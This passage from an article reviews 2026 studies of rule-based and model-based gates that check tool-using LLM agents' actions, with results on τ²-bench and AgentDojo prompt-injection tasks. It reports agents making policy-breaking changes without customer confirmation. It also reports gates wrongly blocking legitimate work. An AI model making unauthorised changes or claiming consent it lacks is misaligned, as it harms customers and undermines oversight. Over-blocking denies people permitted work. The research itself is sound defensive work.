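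Checkers that use a language model don't always do worse than written rules. Yu and colleagues also built a checker in which a language model reviewed the whole conversation before each change. Agents completed 47.2 per cent of the airline tasks with this checker and 47.6 per cent with the written rules, but conversations took 74 per cent longer with the language model. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave the same facts to a set of logic rules, a hand-coded scoring program and a language model, and all three decided the 20 test cases correctly. Twenty cases are too few to show which is most accurate. The advantage of the logic rules is that an auditor can derive each decision from the recorded facts.

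### Facts missing from the record

A rule that requires an approval is useful only if the system records approvals. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules in a logic that can refer to earlier events. The rule for irreversible actions is:

□∀*a*. (destructive(*a*) → ◆approved(*a*))

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier time", so every destructive action must come after an approval of that action. The other rules cover payments, sending data out, switching off protections and changing settings.

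Kekatos and colleagues applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and email, sometimes while an attacker tries to misdirect them. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The approval condition was therefore always false, and the rule for destructive actions amounted to a ban on them. The five rules fired on 36 of 123 attack-free runs (29.3 per cent). In each of those runs, a log entry reading "no approval on record" would have been true but would not have shown whether the action was wrong.

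The rules work better when the record contains more of the relevant facts. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the payment rule with one that fires only if the payee has never appeared in the account's earlier data as a sender or recipient. False alarms in the banking tasks fell from 11 of 25 runs to 6, but the share of successful attacks the rule detected also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. The approval rules could check for permission in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, where agents and customers exchange several messages and 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs contained the customer's explicit permission before a change.

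AgentDojo also doesn't record times, so rules can't use conditions such as "consent within the last 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event carry 12 fields, including the time, an approval number and the state before and after the action. The software must also interpret these fields correctly. An early version of their software recognised approvals partly by the letters "ack", as in "acknowledge", and so confused them with unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

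The form of a rule determines whether a call goes ahead when a fact is missing. "Block unless the customer has confirmed" stops the call, while "block if the flight has departed" allows it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the first form for confirmations and authorisations. Their software also accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has agreed.

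### Why one gate worked and another did not

The NOMOS rules changed the agent's behaviour considerably. Yu and colleagues measured violations with the hand-written reference rules, which were separate from the rules the gate enforced. A "change" in the table is a tool call that alters the company's data.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
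| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Changes per conversation | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed more tasks, because a forbidden change to a booking usually made the task fail. Neither difference in the "tasks completed" row is statistically significant on its own. On the airline tasks, however, the agent with the gate was significantly more likely to succeed on every attempt when given two, three or four.

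The violation rates depend on how one interprets the policy's requirement that the customer give an explicit "yes" before a change. The table assumes a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the rates without the gate drop to 36.8 and 13.6 per cent, and those with it are 2.6 and 5.3 per cent. The gate still helps, but much of its apparent benefit in the retail tasks comes from the stricter interpretation. Yu and colleagues work for the company Corners, which has published the rules but not the software.

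Im also studied gates on τ²-bench, in 2,160 conversations, and found no significant effect. Without gates, agents made a change in a task that called for none in 19.3 per cent of airline conversations and 0.8 per cent of retail ones, so the retail gate had almost nothing to prevent. Im compared having no gate with the strictest of three settings, the only one that could block a change, so the weaker settings don't explain the result.

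One likely reason is that Im's gate was a language model that received at most the last 20 messages, each cut off after 800 characters. About 59 per cent of retail tool results were longer than this limit. In one retail conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result. The gate rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the software then ended the conversation. Im traced this fault in individual conversations but did not measure how much it contributed to the overall result. The gate also rarely intervened, ending only 15 of the 540 conversations under the strictest setting.

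The two studies also counted different errors. Im counted changes in tasks that called for no change, whereas Yu and colleagues also counted appropriate changes that the agent made without asking first. Missing confirmations accounted for 61 per cent of their gate's refusals in the airline tasks and 84 per cent in the retail tasks. Software can easily check for a recorded "yes", but deciding whether to refuse a request often requires several facts and some interpretation. Im's result is therefore evidence against a gate with poor information, and provides little evidence about written rules. The purchasing agents in Zhang's experiment similarly failed when the gate's task state was wrong.

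### The case for written rules

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) argue for written rules because their guarantee doesn't depend on a theory of the model. Their system, FORGE, uses Datalog, a logic language for databases. A Datalog program always finishes and derives the same decision from the same facts. Engineers can check the rules for contradictions before deployment and ask under what conditions a sensitive action would be possible.

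FORGE never runs an action that the rules forbid, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts. As in the Simplex argument for aircraft, this holds regardless of why the agent proposed the action. Palumbo and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the formal rules, not the translation of a written policy into them.

One test of FORGE used a team of agents that investigates the side effects of drugs. The agents need a supervisor's approval before they query a US Food and Drug Administration database. When only the prompt stated this rule, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, because an agent whose query was refused requested approval and tried again. All 15 final answers were correct in both cases. On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate of three leading models from 74.7 to 81.5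 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

Engineers can also correct a written rule precisely. The faulty rule about overdue bills also covered a second tool, which reactivates a customer's phone line. The replay found no wrong refusals in 44 calls to that tool, so engineers could remove the rule from payment requests and keep it for phone lines.

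FORGE also tracks provenance, meaning which earlier messages and documents could have influenced an action. In simplified form, its rule against leaking confidential data is:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, Earlier), tainted(Earlier).
deny(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

The first two lines mark untrusted input and everything that depends on it. Similar lines mark confidential data. The last line blocks a message to an outsider if the message carries both marks.

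FORGE counts every message in the model's history as a possible influence, whether or not the network used it, so a record like this doesn't explain the model's choice. Suppose an agent opens a supplier's brochure and a salary file, then emails a customer the shop's opening hours. The rule blocks the email even if nothing in it came from either document.

This caution can prevent a lot of useful work. On AgentDojo tasks without an attack, agents completed 83.7 per cent without FORGE. With FORGE, they completed 62.5 per cent under rules that check where an action's target came from, and 33.2 per cent under stricter rules that block important actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the NOMOS rules reduced success without an attack from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent. Those rules accept only recipients, channels and links that the user has named, but the tasks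 often require the agent to find them in other people's messages. Yu and colleagues conclude that adjusting this rule cannot avoid the loss, because the rule cannot distinguish a link that a colleague shared from one that an attacker planted.
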